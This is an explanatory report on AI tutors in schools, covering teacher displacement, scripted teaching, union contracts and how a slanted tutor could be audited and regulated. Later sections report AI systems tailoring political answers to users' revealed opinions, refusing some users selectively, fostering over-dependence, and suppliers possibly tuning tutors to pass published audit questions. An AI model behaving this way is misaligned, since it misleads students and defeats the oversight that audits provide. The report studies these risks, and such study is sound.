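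Earlier projects also needed expensive infrastructure. Channel One spent about $200 million equipping schools before it could reach their students, and the Samoan government had to build studios and run electricity to remote villages. A company can now add a tutor to laptops that schools have already bought. This makes an AI tutor cheaper for schools to try, and should make it cheaper to drop, as long as they can keep their students' work and records. But parents and legislators may have less time to object. They usually hear about new studios or a billion-dollar textbook programme well before children use them, whereas a software update can reach every classroom in a country overnight.

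## Are teachers being displaced, and what is lost if they are?

Samoan teachers kept their jobs when schools introduced television, but they lost control of their lessons. AI tutors could have the same effect, or they could leave schools with fewer teachers or with supervisors who do not teach. The United States has had no national fall in teaching jobs that can be traced to AI. Some private schools have replaced teachers with supervisors, though the best-known of them pays its supervisors more than most teachers earn. Teachers' loss of control over lessons is harder to measure than job losses, but it matters most for capture, because it is much harder to give every student the same slanted lesson when teachers can depart from central instructions.

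### Teaching posts in the United States

One in four American public schools has lost at least 15% of its students since 2019, yet the number of teachers has grown. *Fewer students, more teachers* (Morton, 2026) reported in November that districts were reluctant to cut staff even as enrolment fell. If AI were already replacing teachers on a large scale, we would most likely see it in districts with fewer students and tight budgets.

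Recent school staffing cuts have ordinary budgetary explanations. Chicago sent layoff notices to 283 school employees in December 2026. *Facing a midyear budget gap, Chicago Public Schools sends layoff notices* (Amin, 2026) traces them to a budget that counted on $150 million from the state that was never guaranteed. Philadelphia plans to cut $60 million every year until 2030, according to *Philly plans $60 million in budget cuts every year until 2030* (Redelmeier, 2026). Its first cuts fall mostly on the central office, including nearly 200 vacant posts, and it would lay off no teachers next year. The superintendent expects staff cuts later if enrolment keeps falling.

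National totals could hide a small effect. A school might leave a physics post empty because software covers the lessons, while the district hires more special education teachers and its total still rises. Pressure to replace teachers may also come later, since a superintendent who has to cut 100 posts in 2029 will probably consider a cheap AI tutor more seriously than one who has money to spare.

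### Alpha School and its guides

Alpha School, a chain of American private schools that began in Austin in 2014, has no traditional teachers. Students spend about two hours each morning on laptops, with half an hour each for maths, reading, science and social studies, and attend workshops on practical skills in the afternoon. Adults called "guides" motivate the students but do not plan lessons or grade homework, according to Arshad (2026), in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day*.

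Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses* (2026) reports that Alpha Schools planned to grow from a dozen campuses to about 50 this school year. Most campuses charge between $40,000 and $75,000 a year. The chain is still tiny, with about 1,500 students, or 30 per campus, according to the New York Times.

Alpha's job adverts in Oklahoma offered its supervisors, called guides, $100,000 to $150,000, two to three times what a new public school teacher earns there, according to Oklahoma City Free Press' *An all-AI private school with no teachers is set to open*. This runs against the common fear that schools will replace teachers with cheap supervisors. Guides need a bachelor's degree in any subject but no teaching certificate. A public school that copied the model could hire uncertified supervisors and pay them less, though there is no sign yet of schools doing this widely.

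It is also unclear how much of Alpha's teaching comes from an AI tutor as defined here. In 2025 an Alpha parent wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* that the students' platform contained no generative AI and was closer to a "turbocharged spreadsheet checklist" that scheduled repeat exercises. The parent admired the school, but thought that the guides mattered a great deal and that most children worked well over two hours, until about noon. Alpha now markets its app, TimeBack, as an AI tutor, and its staff train models to teach, but much of the evidence about Alpha so far concerns exercise software and well-paid guides.

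In July 2025, IXL closed the account of Alpha School, a chain that had used its exercises, for breaking IXL's terms of service. IXL told WIRED that it did not recommend its software as a replacement for "trained, caring teachers" (quoted in Underwood, 2025, *Five Stories Buried in WIRED’s Bombshell Alpha School Investigation*).

A school without teachers also has fewer people who might catch a bad lesson. Former employees told 404 Media that Alpha's AI produced faulty lesson plans, which sometimes did "more harm than good", according to internal documents. Alpha says the reporters relied on selected examples and people it had fired. Whoever is right, a guide whose job doesn't include the curriculum is less likely than a history teacher to notice that a social studies lesson leaves out one side of a strike.

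### Do Alpha's students learn twice as fast?

Alpha says its students learn twice as fast as others. It compares each student's gain on a standardised test, MAP Growth, with the typical gain of students who started at the same level. For a third grader of average reading ability, a typical gain from autumn to winter might be 7 points, so a gain of 14 would count as "2x growth".

The method is unreliable for strong older students, as Piper (2026) explains in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*. A ninth grader who reads better than 90% of her age group typically gains only 0.23 points in a year. If she gains 2 points, which could easily happen by chance, her growth is almost nine times the typical rate. An Alpha parent alleges that the school then averages these ratios across students. If she is averaged with a third grader who gained exactly the typical 7 points, their average ratio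 is nearly 5, even though their combined gain of 9 points is only about 1.2 times the typical 7.23.

Alpha aims for students to double the typical gain in maths and reading, but only 42% did so in both subjects, according to a New York Times review of the chain's internal data reported by Arshad. About half of the students in kindergarten to eighth grade missed the maths target, and about a fifth missed the reading target. About a fifth of the private school students had started in the lower half nationally in maths, and only 37% of that group met the target by winter.

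Students who miss this target have not failed, since the typical student makes only half that progress. It would be impressive if 42% of students at an ordinary school did this well. But Alpha's students are far from ordinary, because most have rich parents and the school interviews applicants and offers prizes for good scores. *‘What if I told you this school had no teachers?’* (Daniel, 2026) quotes Justin Reich of MIT, who thinks Alpha should compare its students with those at other elite private schools.

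Outside researchers have had little chance to check Alpha School's claims. Randolph's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* reports that, as of August 2026, the company had not released the data behind them. In *Alpha’s Mid-Year Report Card Is In. Here’s What the Data Actually Says*, the company says its principal gave the test results to Gemini and Claude and asked how Alpha compared with the country's most elite private schools. Language models can do the arithmetic for such a comparison, but they cannot determine how much the same children would have learned elsewhere.

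Unbound Academy, a free school in Arizona, is a rougher but more useful comparison because it uses Alpha's model and cannot pick its students. In its first year, 10% of its students were proficient in maths and 28% in English. The statewide figures were 34% and 42%, and the school had projected 60% and 65%. Meyer concludes in *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?* that it is much harder to make successful students than to select them. Meyer works for Amplify, which sells competing materials, but the scores come from Unbound's own board.

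Unbound's scores are strong evidence against Alpha's claim that it could achieve its private school results with any student. They do not show that Unbound's students learned less than they would have elsewhere, because the students may have started well behind and the school teaches online.

The software has since reached about 2,600 public school students in Texas and South Carolina. Houston is trying it at two schools. The superintendent said students there had spent more time on the apps than planned and had lost time for other activities. We could learn more about teachers' jobs from these trials than from the private campuses, because public schools have to take the students who live nearby and pay their staff from public budgets.

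### Scripted lessons in Kenya

At Alpha, software teaches the lessons and an adult motivates the students. Bridge International Academies, a chain of low-cost private schools in Kenya, kept its teachers but had them follow detailed lessons on a tablet. Head office wrote the scripts, and headteachers also had scripts for observing lessons and giving feedback. One of the founders said the company wanted "to operate like McDonald's". The system is the best test of what happens when teachers lose most of their discretion, although it did not depend on AI.

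Bridge's scholarship programme used a nationwide lottery to allocate 10,000 two-year places among more than 25,000 applicants. *Can Education be Standardized?* (Gray-Lobe, Keats and colleagues, 2022) compared the winners with the losers, who differed only by luck. Many winners did not attend Bridge and some losers did, so winning raised the chance of enrolling by only about a third (33 percentage points). To estimate how much enrolling changed scores, the study in effect divided the gap in scores between all winners and all losers by that third. For example, a gap of 0.27 standard deviations would imply that enrolling raised scores by about 0.81 standard deviations.

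In two years at Bridge, primary students learned as much as students elsewhere in Kenya would in an estimated 2.89 years, or 0.89 years extra. By the calculation used for the persuasion experiments, a randomly chosen Bridge student would outscore a randomly chosen student from the comparison group about 72% of the time. In the pre-primary classes, the estimated gain was 1.48 years.

The weakest students benefited most, and gains were similar for students of experienced and inexperienced teachers. Bridge students also did better on questions that required reasoning, so there was no sign that they had merely been drilled in facts. A test of creative thinking showed no significant difference.

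Bridge is the clearest case of lower-paid staff teaching lessons written by others. Its teachers earned between a fifth and a third of what public school teachers did and worked longer hours, including Saturdays. Just under a quarter had any education beyond secondary school, compared with three quarters of teachers in other schools. But Bridge taught only about 1% of Kenya's primary students, and the trial did not measure whether it cost any public school teacher a job.

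The trial did not isolate the effect of the scripts either. Bridge also monitored its teachers closely, taught for longer and had fewer absences, any of which could have raised scores. In *Civil society organisations highlight limitations of new study* (GI-ESCR, 2022), human rights and education groups urged governments not to use the results to justify expanding for-profit schools and scripted teaching. The evaluation's funders also overlapped with Bridge's investors, who included Bill Gates and the World Bank's investment arm, although none of the researchers took money from Bridge. These are fair reasons to be cautious about copying the whole package, but the lottery makes the learning gains hard to dismiss.

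Critics also say that scripts make teachers ignore their students. But according to an article from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (2022), Bridge wrote checks on students' understanding into its lessons, and the researchers found that its teachers were more responsive. A script can evidently include prompts to check whether the class has followed, but it cannot easily include instructions for responding to a student who says that his grandfather remembers an event differently.

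Teachers who use scripted lessons need not be poorly paid. Bridge's parent company, NewGlobe, later cut its private schools in Kenya from 405 to 112 and now mostly serves governments, which employ the teachers on normal public terms and set the curriculum. This answers much of the objection about wages, but it gives a ministry control over the wording of each lesson as well as the syllabus, which is a new risk if the ministry wants to slant history.

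### The virtual teacher in Lancashire

In December 2025, staff at the Valley Leadership Academy in Bacup, Lancashire, went on strike over a "virtual teacher". The teacher was a person, not an AI system, and taught maths by video from Devon, about 300 miles away, to the top sets in years 9 to 11 (roughly ages 13 to 16). *Staff to strike over school’s virtual maths teacher* (Chantler-Hicks) reports that members of the National Education Union (NEU) voted 82% in favour of the strike and planned six days of action. The socialist site WSWS (2025), which backed the strikers, put their number at 15, half of the teaching staff.

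Star Academies, which runs the school, said that it could not find enough specialist maths teachers locally, and that children in poor areas deserved excellent teaching too. It was not trying to save on wages, since the virtual teacher got £3,000 a year above the normal scale and the school paid for a second adult in the room. Hello Rayo's *Bacup school staff strike over 'virtual' maths teacher* reported that Star agreed this adult would be a qualified teacher at Bacup, but that some of its other schools had no such promise. The NEU said that Star had still not guaranteed a qualified teacher for every lesson.

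The strikers mainly objected to the teacher's absence from the room. Central Radio's *Union boss on school picket line over use of ‘virtual maths teacher’* reports that Daniel Kebede, the NEU's general secretary, told them they were defending the relationship between teacher and pupil. A student too embarrassed to ask for help in front of a camera may well lose something. Star called the feedback from its earlier pilots "overwhelmingly positive", but positive feedback does not show how much the students learned.

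The arrangement in Bacup poses little risk of capture, because one qualified person still teaches the lesson and another hears it. An AI tutor with an unqualified adult at the back of the room could look much the same to a student, but there might be nobody present who knows the subject well enough to question what the tutor said.

### Tutoring with and without people

Researchers have begun to test whether students learn more when a person is involved. Stanford's Tutor CoPilot is an AI tool that advises human tutors while they teach maths by text chat, and students never talk to it. When a student makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button to see several suggested replies, then use, edit or ignore them.

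In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) randomly gave an AI tool of the same name to about half of 783 tutors, who taught 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6 over about seven weeks. Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a session's topic, as judged by a short test at its end. The gain was up to 9 points for students of lower-rated tutors. Tutors with the tool asked more probing questions and gave empty praise less often. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year, while the paper cites an estimate of at least $4,800 a year for coaching a teacher in person.

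Tutors clicked on the tool only about once per session on average, so small gains are unsurprising. The researchers estimate that a full year might raise scores on a standard maths test by 0.024 standard deviations, only about a tenth of the gain in the Sierra Leone trial of Google's tutor. The two trials used different tests and students, so their gains are not directly comparable. CoPilot looks cheap and useful, especially for weaker tutors, but far from transformative.

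This trial also compared people who had AI with people who did not, so it cannot show how well an AI tutor would work alone. Randolph describes a Harvard physics course in which the median student learned more than twice as much when taught only by an AI tutor that the professors had trained as in a class built around active learning. But Harvard students are unusually capable and motivated. Kelly Miller, one of the researchers, uses AI to teach the basics so that class time can go to harder work. Miller also asked "what's the point?" of a school where teachers and students have no relationship.

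Many schoolchildren barely use an AI tutor unless someone makes them. In two randomised trials described in Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*, 40% to 47% of students never used the platform, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. The article also cites a Stanford review that found the strongest results when AI supported human tutors and much less convincing results when it worked alone.

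This suggests that one of the main ways adults help is by getting students to do the work, which is what Alpha pays its guides to do. But a school could keep an adult for that purpose and let software decide everything the students learn. Test scores might stay high, but a slanted history course could reach every student without any teacher having looked at it.

### Why teachers make capture harder

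Suppose a ministry orders schools to teach that the Seattle strikers of 1919 wanted a revolution, without mentioning their wages. If 1,000 history teachers have 25 students each, and 30% of the teachers mention the wages anyway, 7,500 of the 25,000 students hear about them. If one AI tutor teaches all 25,000 students and follows the order, none of them hears about the wages in the lesson.

The difference grows if students have several teachers. If a student has three history teachers and each has a separate 30% chance of departing from the order, she has a 66% chance of hearing the other account at least once (1 minus 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). She would have no such chance if she used the same AI tutor for three years.

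An order is also harder to hide when teachers have to carry it out. If 1,000 teachers each had a 1% chance of telling a journalist, the chance that all of them would keep quiet would be about 1 in 23,000. For five engineers, each as likely to talk, it would be 95%. Engineers may be more willing to talk than teachers, but even if each had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that all five would keep quiet would be 59%. These figures assume that people decide independently, which they would not do in a frightened profession.

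The 30% figure is invented, but teachers do ignore instructions, as many in China apparently did when the new politics course called for more discussion in class. Governments can also reduce this independence without software. In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish teachers and political opponents, and nearly all the others later joined the party's teachers' league. Where teachers fear for their jobs, the share who disobey an order may be close to zero, so replacing them with an AI tutor would remove little protection. Replacing them removes the most protection where they are still free enough to disagree.

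An AI tutor may not follow instructions perfectly either. Musk had trouble getting Grok to lean the way he wanted, and a developer may have trained its model to resist telling lies. But whoever controls the tutor can correct it everywhere at once or buy another, which is faster and attracts less attention than replacing 300 disobedient teachers.

Schools could keep much of this protection while using AI tutors if teachers taught the disputed subjects themselves or discussed the tutor's account in class. A teacher who sees only a dashboard of scores still has her job, but she cannot provide this protection because she doesn't know what the tutor told her students.

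### Bad teachers and missing ones

By the same calculation, teachers' refusal can also harm students. If a ministry orders schools to teach evolution and 30% of 1,000 biology teachers refuse, 7,500 students lose out. In a 2007 national survey, the political scientists Michael Berkman and Eric Plutzer found that about 13% of American high-school biology teachers openly promoted creationism or intelligent design in class. A good AI tutor would have taught those teachers' students better.

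Teachers can also indoctrinate. A charismatic teacher who mocks every objection might leave students less open to other views than a bland chatbot would, and parents may never hear about it. But teachers err in different ways, so a student misled by one has a fair chance of meeting a better one. An AI tutor's consistency may be worth more than this variety in teaching established science, but variety seems the better protection in contested history, because nobody can be trusted to choose the one account that everyone hears.

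In many places the choice is between an AI tutor and no teacher. UNESCO has estimated that the world needs 44 million more primary and secondary teachers by 2030. An AI tutor in a village without a physics teacher doesn't take anyone's job or remove a check on what students hear. Mexico's television schools did a lot of good in such places, and El Salvador's AI programme may do the same. The risk is that a government will cover its shortage with software and later stop trying to train and pay teachers.

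Bridge's results also make it hard to defend giving every teacher complete discretion in every subject. A poorly trained teacher with a good script can apparently teach better than a trained one without it, at least under a headteacher's supervision. The gains were largest for the youngest children, who are learning letters and numbers. Slant matters least in those lessons, so a ministry could script early reading and arithmetic closely while leaving teachers much more freedom in history and politics.

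### Laws, contracts and the unions

In May 2026, Oklahoma passed one of the clearest legal protections for teachers. It requires every school district to have an AI policy and gives educators the final decision over any instruction, grading or placement that uses AI. The law does not apply to private schools, so Alpha can operate in Oklahoma without teachers. California and Illinois require a qualified person to teach community college courses, but those laws do not cover schools.

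Older rules have protected teachers too. Charter schools, which are independent but publicly funded, need state approval, and at least nine states have refused Alpha's applications. Pennsylvania's Department of Education called the model "untested", The 74 reported. The state's largest teachers' union, PSEA (2025), argued that when legislators wrote the charter school law, they had never imagined a school that replaced teachers with AI.

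Public money can still reach such schools through vouchers. Texas's education board also rejected Alpha's bid to open a charter school, but another state agency then accepted most of its Texas campuses into a voucher scheme that helps families pay private school fees. Admission did not depend on whether the teaching worked, which a spokesperson said "wasn't relevant" (Churchill, 2026, *Texas Rejected an AI-Driven School's Bid to Open a Charter*).

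Unions have had some success in writing protections into contracts, but in 2025 Education Week reported that few American teachers' contracts covered AI. Talks in Ithaca, New York, broke down that summer partly because the union wanted a ban on replacing staff with generative AI. The National Education Association, the country's largest teachers' union, voted to draft model terms for its local branches.

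Los Angeles teachers won stronger terms in 2026. According to UTLA's *Tentative Agreement Reached*, their contract bars the district from using AI to replace union members, or to do work they generally do, without the union's written agreement. It also bars the district from using AI to watch employees or students. In June, Seattle's union asked for a broader restriction. SEA's *Artificial Intelligence Proposal* (2026) would stop the district from promoting AI that reduces union members' work at all unless the union agrees in writing. Read literally, this might let the union block a program that marks spelling tests, which many teachers would welcome.

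Most of these unions accept AI as a help to teachers and oppose it as a substitute. UNESCO's 2024 framework on the AI skills teachers need similarly treats AI as support for their work, and includes protecting teachers' rights among its principles. The framework is only advice, whereas a union can enforce a contract. Unions also have members' jobs to protect, so they would probably oppose a tutor that replaced teachers even if it taught children better. That is a reason to check their claims about learning, but their contracts are no less useful to students who need somebody in the room who can question a lesson.

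Contracts protect teachers' jobs better than their discretion over how they teach. Under the Los Angeles clause, the district could not replace a history teacher with an AI tutor without the union's consent. But if the district lifted its ban on student AI, it might still require her to assign the tutor's lessons and follow its order of topics, as long as she kept her job. Oklahoma's law protects discretion more directly by giving educators the final say over instruction, but a teacher can overrule an AI tutor only if she knows what it has been telling her students.

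## Can transparency and outside testing expose a slanted tutor?

Outside testing can expose a slanted tutor if the testers use the same product as the students, ask each question many times and vary who seems to be asking. Disclosure helps mainly by explaining a slant that somebody has already found. The European and English rules on AI in education call for some testing and some disclosure, but a tutor could comply with them and still give a one-sided account of a strike.

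### What each kind of disclosure could reveal

A controller could disclose at least six things about a tutor. The table shows how each might help a parent whose daughter's tutor leaves the wage demand out of its account of the Seattle strike.

| Disclosure | Slant it could reveal | What a reader could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Heavy reliance on one side's accounts, such as newspapers hostile to the strike | How post-training changed the model's answers |
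| Behaviour guidelines | A deliberate policy, such as never discussing labour disputes | Answers that depart from the policy, and instructions that the tutor company adds |
| System prompt | An order to leave out wages or to use certain words | Latent bias in the model |
| Approved sources | A list with no union documents on it | How the model summarises the documents it has |
| Change log | The date on which the tutor stopped mentioning wages, and what the supplier changed that day | A slant that was there from the start |
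| Conversation records | The omission itself, even if it affects only some students | Who or what caused it |

Only the conversation records show what the tutor told a student. Other disclosures give clues to why the tutor said it, but they may be incomplete. For example, xAI's published prompts lacked wording that the company later blamed for Grok's behaviour. Broad summaries of training data help even less. European law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish one, but a parent could not tell from a list of large websites that most of the articles about the Seattle strike were hostile to the strikers.

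### What schools can learn from published guidelines

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers the models in all its products, and the December 2025 version had a section on politics with the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". If ChatGPT refused to discuss the Seattle strike, a teacher could at least tell that the refusal was not OpenAI's stated policy.

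A school cannot learn from OpenAI's Model Spec what instructions its tutor has. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models should follow instructions from OpenAI first, then the company that builds the product, then the user, and companies and users can override most of the guidelines. If the tutor company instructed the model to describe strikes by their economic effects, that instruction would therefore rank above a student's request for the strikers' side, within limits OpenAI sets. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends this ranking on the ground that if models judged for themselves which instructions were good for society, OpenAI would be left "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

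According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a blog post about an earlier version of the spec, OpenAI had a rule against helping with "the targeted manipulation of political views". That rule might stop a tutor company from giving each religious group its own account of a strike, but it is less clear that it would stop the company from giving a whole country the same slanted account.

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 that gives reasons for many of its rules. Under it, companies that build on Claude can restrict what it discusses, but Claude should still tell users when it can't help with something. A student would then know to look elsewhere after a refusal, but not after a fluent answer that left out the wage demand.

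Both documents describe what the developers intend, but only testing can show whether the models comply. They also leave gaps. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, the political scientist Timoneda (2026) points out that neither the Spec nor Anthropic's separate statement on political even-handedness covers how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

### How an audit for slant works

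To find out whether a district's history tutor favours employers, a tester can start by writing paired questions, such as "Why did the strikers think they were right?" and "Why did the employers think they were right?", and comparing how fully the tutor answers each. Anthropic tests Claude similarly, by asking it for opposing positions. OpenAI's test has about 500 prompts whose wording varies in how politically slanted it is.

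The tester then repeats each question, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the tutor leaves out the wage demand in one answer out of ten, a tester who asks once has a 10% chance of catching the omission. Asking 20 times raises the chance to 88% (1 − 0.9^20).

The tester should vary the wording too, since a student is more likely to type "were the strikers communists?" than a balanced question. The tester should also pose as different students, such as a girl whose father belongs to a union and one whose family owns a shop, to see whether the tutor tells them different things.

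Finally, auditors have to score the answers. Reading thousands by hand is slow, so they often have another model apply written instructions, then check a sample of its scores against human judgement. A model instructed to look only for false statements would pass the slanted Seattle lesson, because every statement in it is true. The instructions also need to list the facts a fair account would include, such as the wage demand.

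### What 7,500 political conversations showed

Timoneda's September 2026 audit used most of these techniques on six AI systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. In most of its 7,500 conversations, an invented user chatted about a topic and let an opinion show. The user then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for an answer. The scripts differed only in the user's opinion, and each system had 50 conversations with each type of user on each topic.

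GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers from 0 to 10 and recorded refusals separately. Both models were also among the systems tested, but the main results held when Timoneda used either one's scores alone. The scores also agreed fairly well with a human coder's on a sample of 700.

On the abortion question, 0 meant illegal in all cases and 10 meant legal in all cases. GPT took a position in 93% of its answers, averaging 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma refused everyone. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users, but in no more than 5% of its answers to anyone else. Grok usually refused, but when it did answer, its answers were close to supporting a total ban for strong conservatives and averaged about 4 for strong liberals.

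An overall average would hide most of this difference between users. A system whose answers score 8 for liberals and 2 for conservatives averages 5, the same as a system that gives everyone a balanced answer.

The systems were steadier on settled questions. All six condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it. On climate change, four of them gave strong sceptics almost the same answer as everyone else. Gemma refused to answer sceptics about half the time. On a scale where 10 was the scientific consensus, Grok's average fell from 9.6 with no information about the user to 6.8 with a strong sceptic. All six did adapt to the user's opinion about pineapple on pizza. Timoneda concludes that their restraint on politics is a policy, since they can agree with people when nothing is at stake.

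This is good evidence that two classmates could get different answers from the same model because of opinions they had revealed. It is weaker evidence about any particular school product, because Timoneda tested general assistants in English, without a tutor's instructions, on modern controversies. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

### Why the results depend on the prompt

A model's answers can change with the operator's instructions, the earlier conversation or the exact question, and Timoneda's review of other audits shows how much. One audit found that 25 of 26 models scored as left-libertarian on the Political Compass, a questionnaire of fixed political statements. Another found that most models leaned left on questionnaires, but their votes on 48 real Swiss referendums were moderate. In a third, the character described in the system prompt determined the answers,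 regardless of the model. The language of the question also matters. Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, but only 19% in English.

Testers can also stop too early. When Timoneda tested Grok 3 in February 2026, it took a position on abortion in no more than 8% of its first answers. After the user had pressed twice, it took one with 56% of strongly liberal users. DeepSeek and Mistral refused about three quarters of the direct questions, but by then their earlier replies had moved towards the user's opinion. An audit that scored only the answer to the final question would have missed that shift.

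A school cannot assume that a tutor built on GPT or Claude will behave as the underlying model did in an audit. Testers need the finished product, including its instructions, sources and student profiles, and the supplier's permission to test it.

### A benchmark for tutors

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed for AI tutors. Its list of 48 risks includes distorted history, one-sided claims, too much trust in the AI's authority, and ways of being too helpful. For example, if a student working on 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2, a good tutor gets her to check her answer instead of telling her that x is 5 and showing every step.

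One study tested 11 models, most of them small or old, on single questions and on conversations in which a student gradually pushed the tutor towards a particular failure. Three other models judged the replies by majority vote. In the category that covers excessive trust, dependence and emotional attachment, the failure rate rose from 17.7% on single questions to 77.8% in the conversations. In the category that includes distortion and one-sided claims, it fell from about 61% to 12%.

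Neither figure measures slant in history lessons, because every question was about maths, physics or chemistry. The researchers also designed the questions to provoke failures, so ordinary students would probably see fewer. But the size of both changes suggests that single questions are a poor way to test a tutor that students may talk to for half an hour. A district could use the same method for history if it wrote its own questions.

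### Why a school would not notice from its own students

If every student uses the same tutor, a school has nobody to compare them with. Even if it gave half of them a different tutor, it probably could not detect a slant's effect on their opinions.

In the Seattle experiment, the default AI histories shifted readers by d = 0.14 compared with Wikipedia. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 800 students in each group, or 1,600 altogether. The number needed per group is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², or about 15.7/d². Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), and the 2 accounts for uncertainty in both groups' averages.

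A school with 100 students in each group would have only about a 17% chance of detecting that effect. For an 80% chance, the effect would have to be about 0.4, larger than the openly argumentative chatbot's effect on adults.

Assigning tutors by class would require an even larger study, because classmates tend to have similar opinions. If classes had 25 students and 5% of the variation in opinion lay between classes, the study would need about 1,760 students in each group (800 × (1 + 24 × 0.05)).

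A large district could run a trial to measure whether a tutor shifts students' opinions, but it would have to give hundreds of children a tutor it already suspected of slant. It would make more sense to question the tutor directly. An omission that barely changes students' opinions may still be obvious to a historian who reads 20 of the tutor's answers.

### What European and English rules require

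The European Union's AI Act treats four uses of AI in education as high-risk: deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned, deciding what level of education suits them, and detecting cheating in tests. These uses bring duties such as managing risks, keeping records and providing human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems for public authorities that are already in use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

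These duties would not apply to most AI tutors anyway. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), tutoring systems that give students personalised feedback "should not be classified as high-risk", because they generally do not make final decisions about a student's education. A tutor would count as high-risk if, for instance, teachers used its reports to set final grades. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission expects to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. If the final version treats tutors the same way, software that teaches history will face much looser rules than software that marks history exams.

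Even the high-risk rules require developers to look only for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A political slant, such as a lean towards employers in a lesson about a strike, would be hard to fit into any of these categories.

The Act also bans AI that distorts people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting a vulnerability such as their age. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the 2026 amendments did not delay them. But they cover only systems that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. They could well apply to a tutor that pressured children into hurting themselves, but almost certainly not to one that slightly shifted their opinion of strikes.

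Since 2 August 2026, certain AI systems have also had to meet transparency duties, including rules on informing users, according to the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A student can learn from a notice that she is talking to a machine, but not whose instructions it follows.

England's standards for AI products in schools are more detailed. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) says products should not flatter students, mislead them, show unjustified confidence or mix teaching with advertising. Suppliers should record prompts and responses, guard against unauthorised changes, test new versions for safety before release and have a formal complaints process. The rule against misleading students might cover a lesson that hides why workers went on strike. But the standards do not mention political or historical balance, so a supplier could test a product thoroughly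 for safety without checking it for balance.

These standards are also weaker than a law. The minister Bailey (2026) called them "expectations" in *Primary Education*, a written answer to Parliament. Suppliers can declare their own compliance. Teachmate (2026) did so for its teachers' software, and noted that two of its executives had helped the department refine the standards. Companies' experience is useful in writing such rules, but a supplier's own checklist cannot replace outside testing.

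The Education Act 1996 forbids state schools in England from promoting partisan political views in teaching, and requires them to take reasonable steps to present opposing views in a balanced way. These duties fall on the school, not on the company that supplies its AI tutor. A head teacher could fail to meet them without knowing if nobody had tested the tutor.

### Who can act, and what happens to students' privacy

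Disclosure achieves little if nobody who reads it can change anything. A parent who found that a tutor's system prompt told it to omit wages could take this to the school board. But if the contract let the supplier write whatever instructions it liked, the board might only be able to complain. Publishing the prompt would be more useful if the school could also reject changes to it or end the contract without a penalty. Schools also cannot rely on warning students about the slant, since warnings reduced persuasion in some experiments but not in another.

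Conversation records are the most informative disclosure, but also the most dangerous. A child may tell a tutor about her parents' politics, her religion or her health. Removing her name may not protect her, because language models can infer personal details that a text never states, according to research that Timoneda cites. The English standards ask suppliers to log conversations but to store only the minimum data needed for monitoring and safeguarding. In a country that punishes dissent, even that minimum could show which students had asked about strikes.

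Auditors can avoid most of this by using invented students, as Timoneda did, and publishing every transcript. But invented students ask only what the testers think of. A district could partly fill this gap by letting families volunteer conversations that worried them.

### Tutors that change after the test

An audit shows how a tutor behaves on the day of the test, and later versions may behave differently. Timoneda ran the same abortion scripts on Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Their averages looked similar, at 5.10 and 4.72 with refusals counted as 5. But when Grok 3 took a position, it moved towards both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 moved only towards conservatives. Grok 3 is no longer available to test, so the comparison was possible only because the February conversations had been saved.

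A yearly audit would be too slow for a product that its owner can change overnight. It would be better if suppliers told districts whenever they changed the model, the instructions or the approved sources, so that districts could rerun the same questions. Timoneda puts the cost of testing one system at "a modest amount". Testers would need to keep some questions secret, or a supplier could adjust its tutor to do well on the published ones without changing the rest of the history course.

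### Disagreement about what neutral means

Testers must decide what counts as neutral before they can measure how far a tutor is from it. Timoneda defined neutral in advance as 4 to 6 on the abortion scale. On Catalan independence, an answer that the dispute should be resolved within Spain's constitution counted as leaning towards the union, though many people in Madrid would call it neutral.

A tutor can also be neutral in different ways, such as treating both sides alike, declining to take a side, or reporting what experts think. On climate change, treating both sides alike would give sceptics more weight than the evidence supports. Gemma refuses to take any position on abortion, which looks fair to some people, but someone who sees abortion as a plain matter of human rights might call the refusal a slant. When a government runs the outside test, as in China's security review, it can settle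 these disputes in its own favour.

Some tests need much less agreement. People who disagree about the Seattle strike can still accept that a tutor should tell a union member's daughter and a shopkeeper's daughter the same story, and that any account should mention what the strikers wanted. For harder questions, a district could ask people from opposing sides to write the test, then publish the tutor's full answers along with the scores. These people might still disagree about whether the tutor was fair, but they would be arguing about the same text, as parents already can with a textbook.

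## Would public ownership or open curricula prevent capture?

Public ownership can stop a company from slanting an AI tutor for profit, but it also lets a government slant the tutor for political ends. An open curriculum, meaning lessons that anyone may read, copy and change, makes a slant easier to find and correct, though schools may still have reasons to adopt the slanted version. Both work better where teachers can depart from the lessons and schools can move their work to another system. The public chatbots now running in Australian and German schools still depend on models that companies built.

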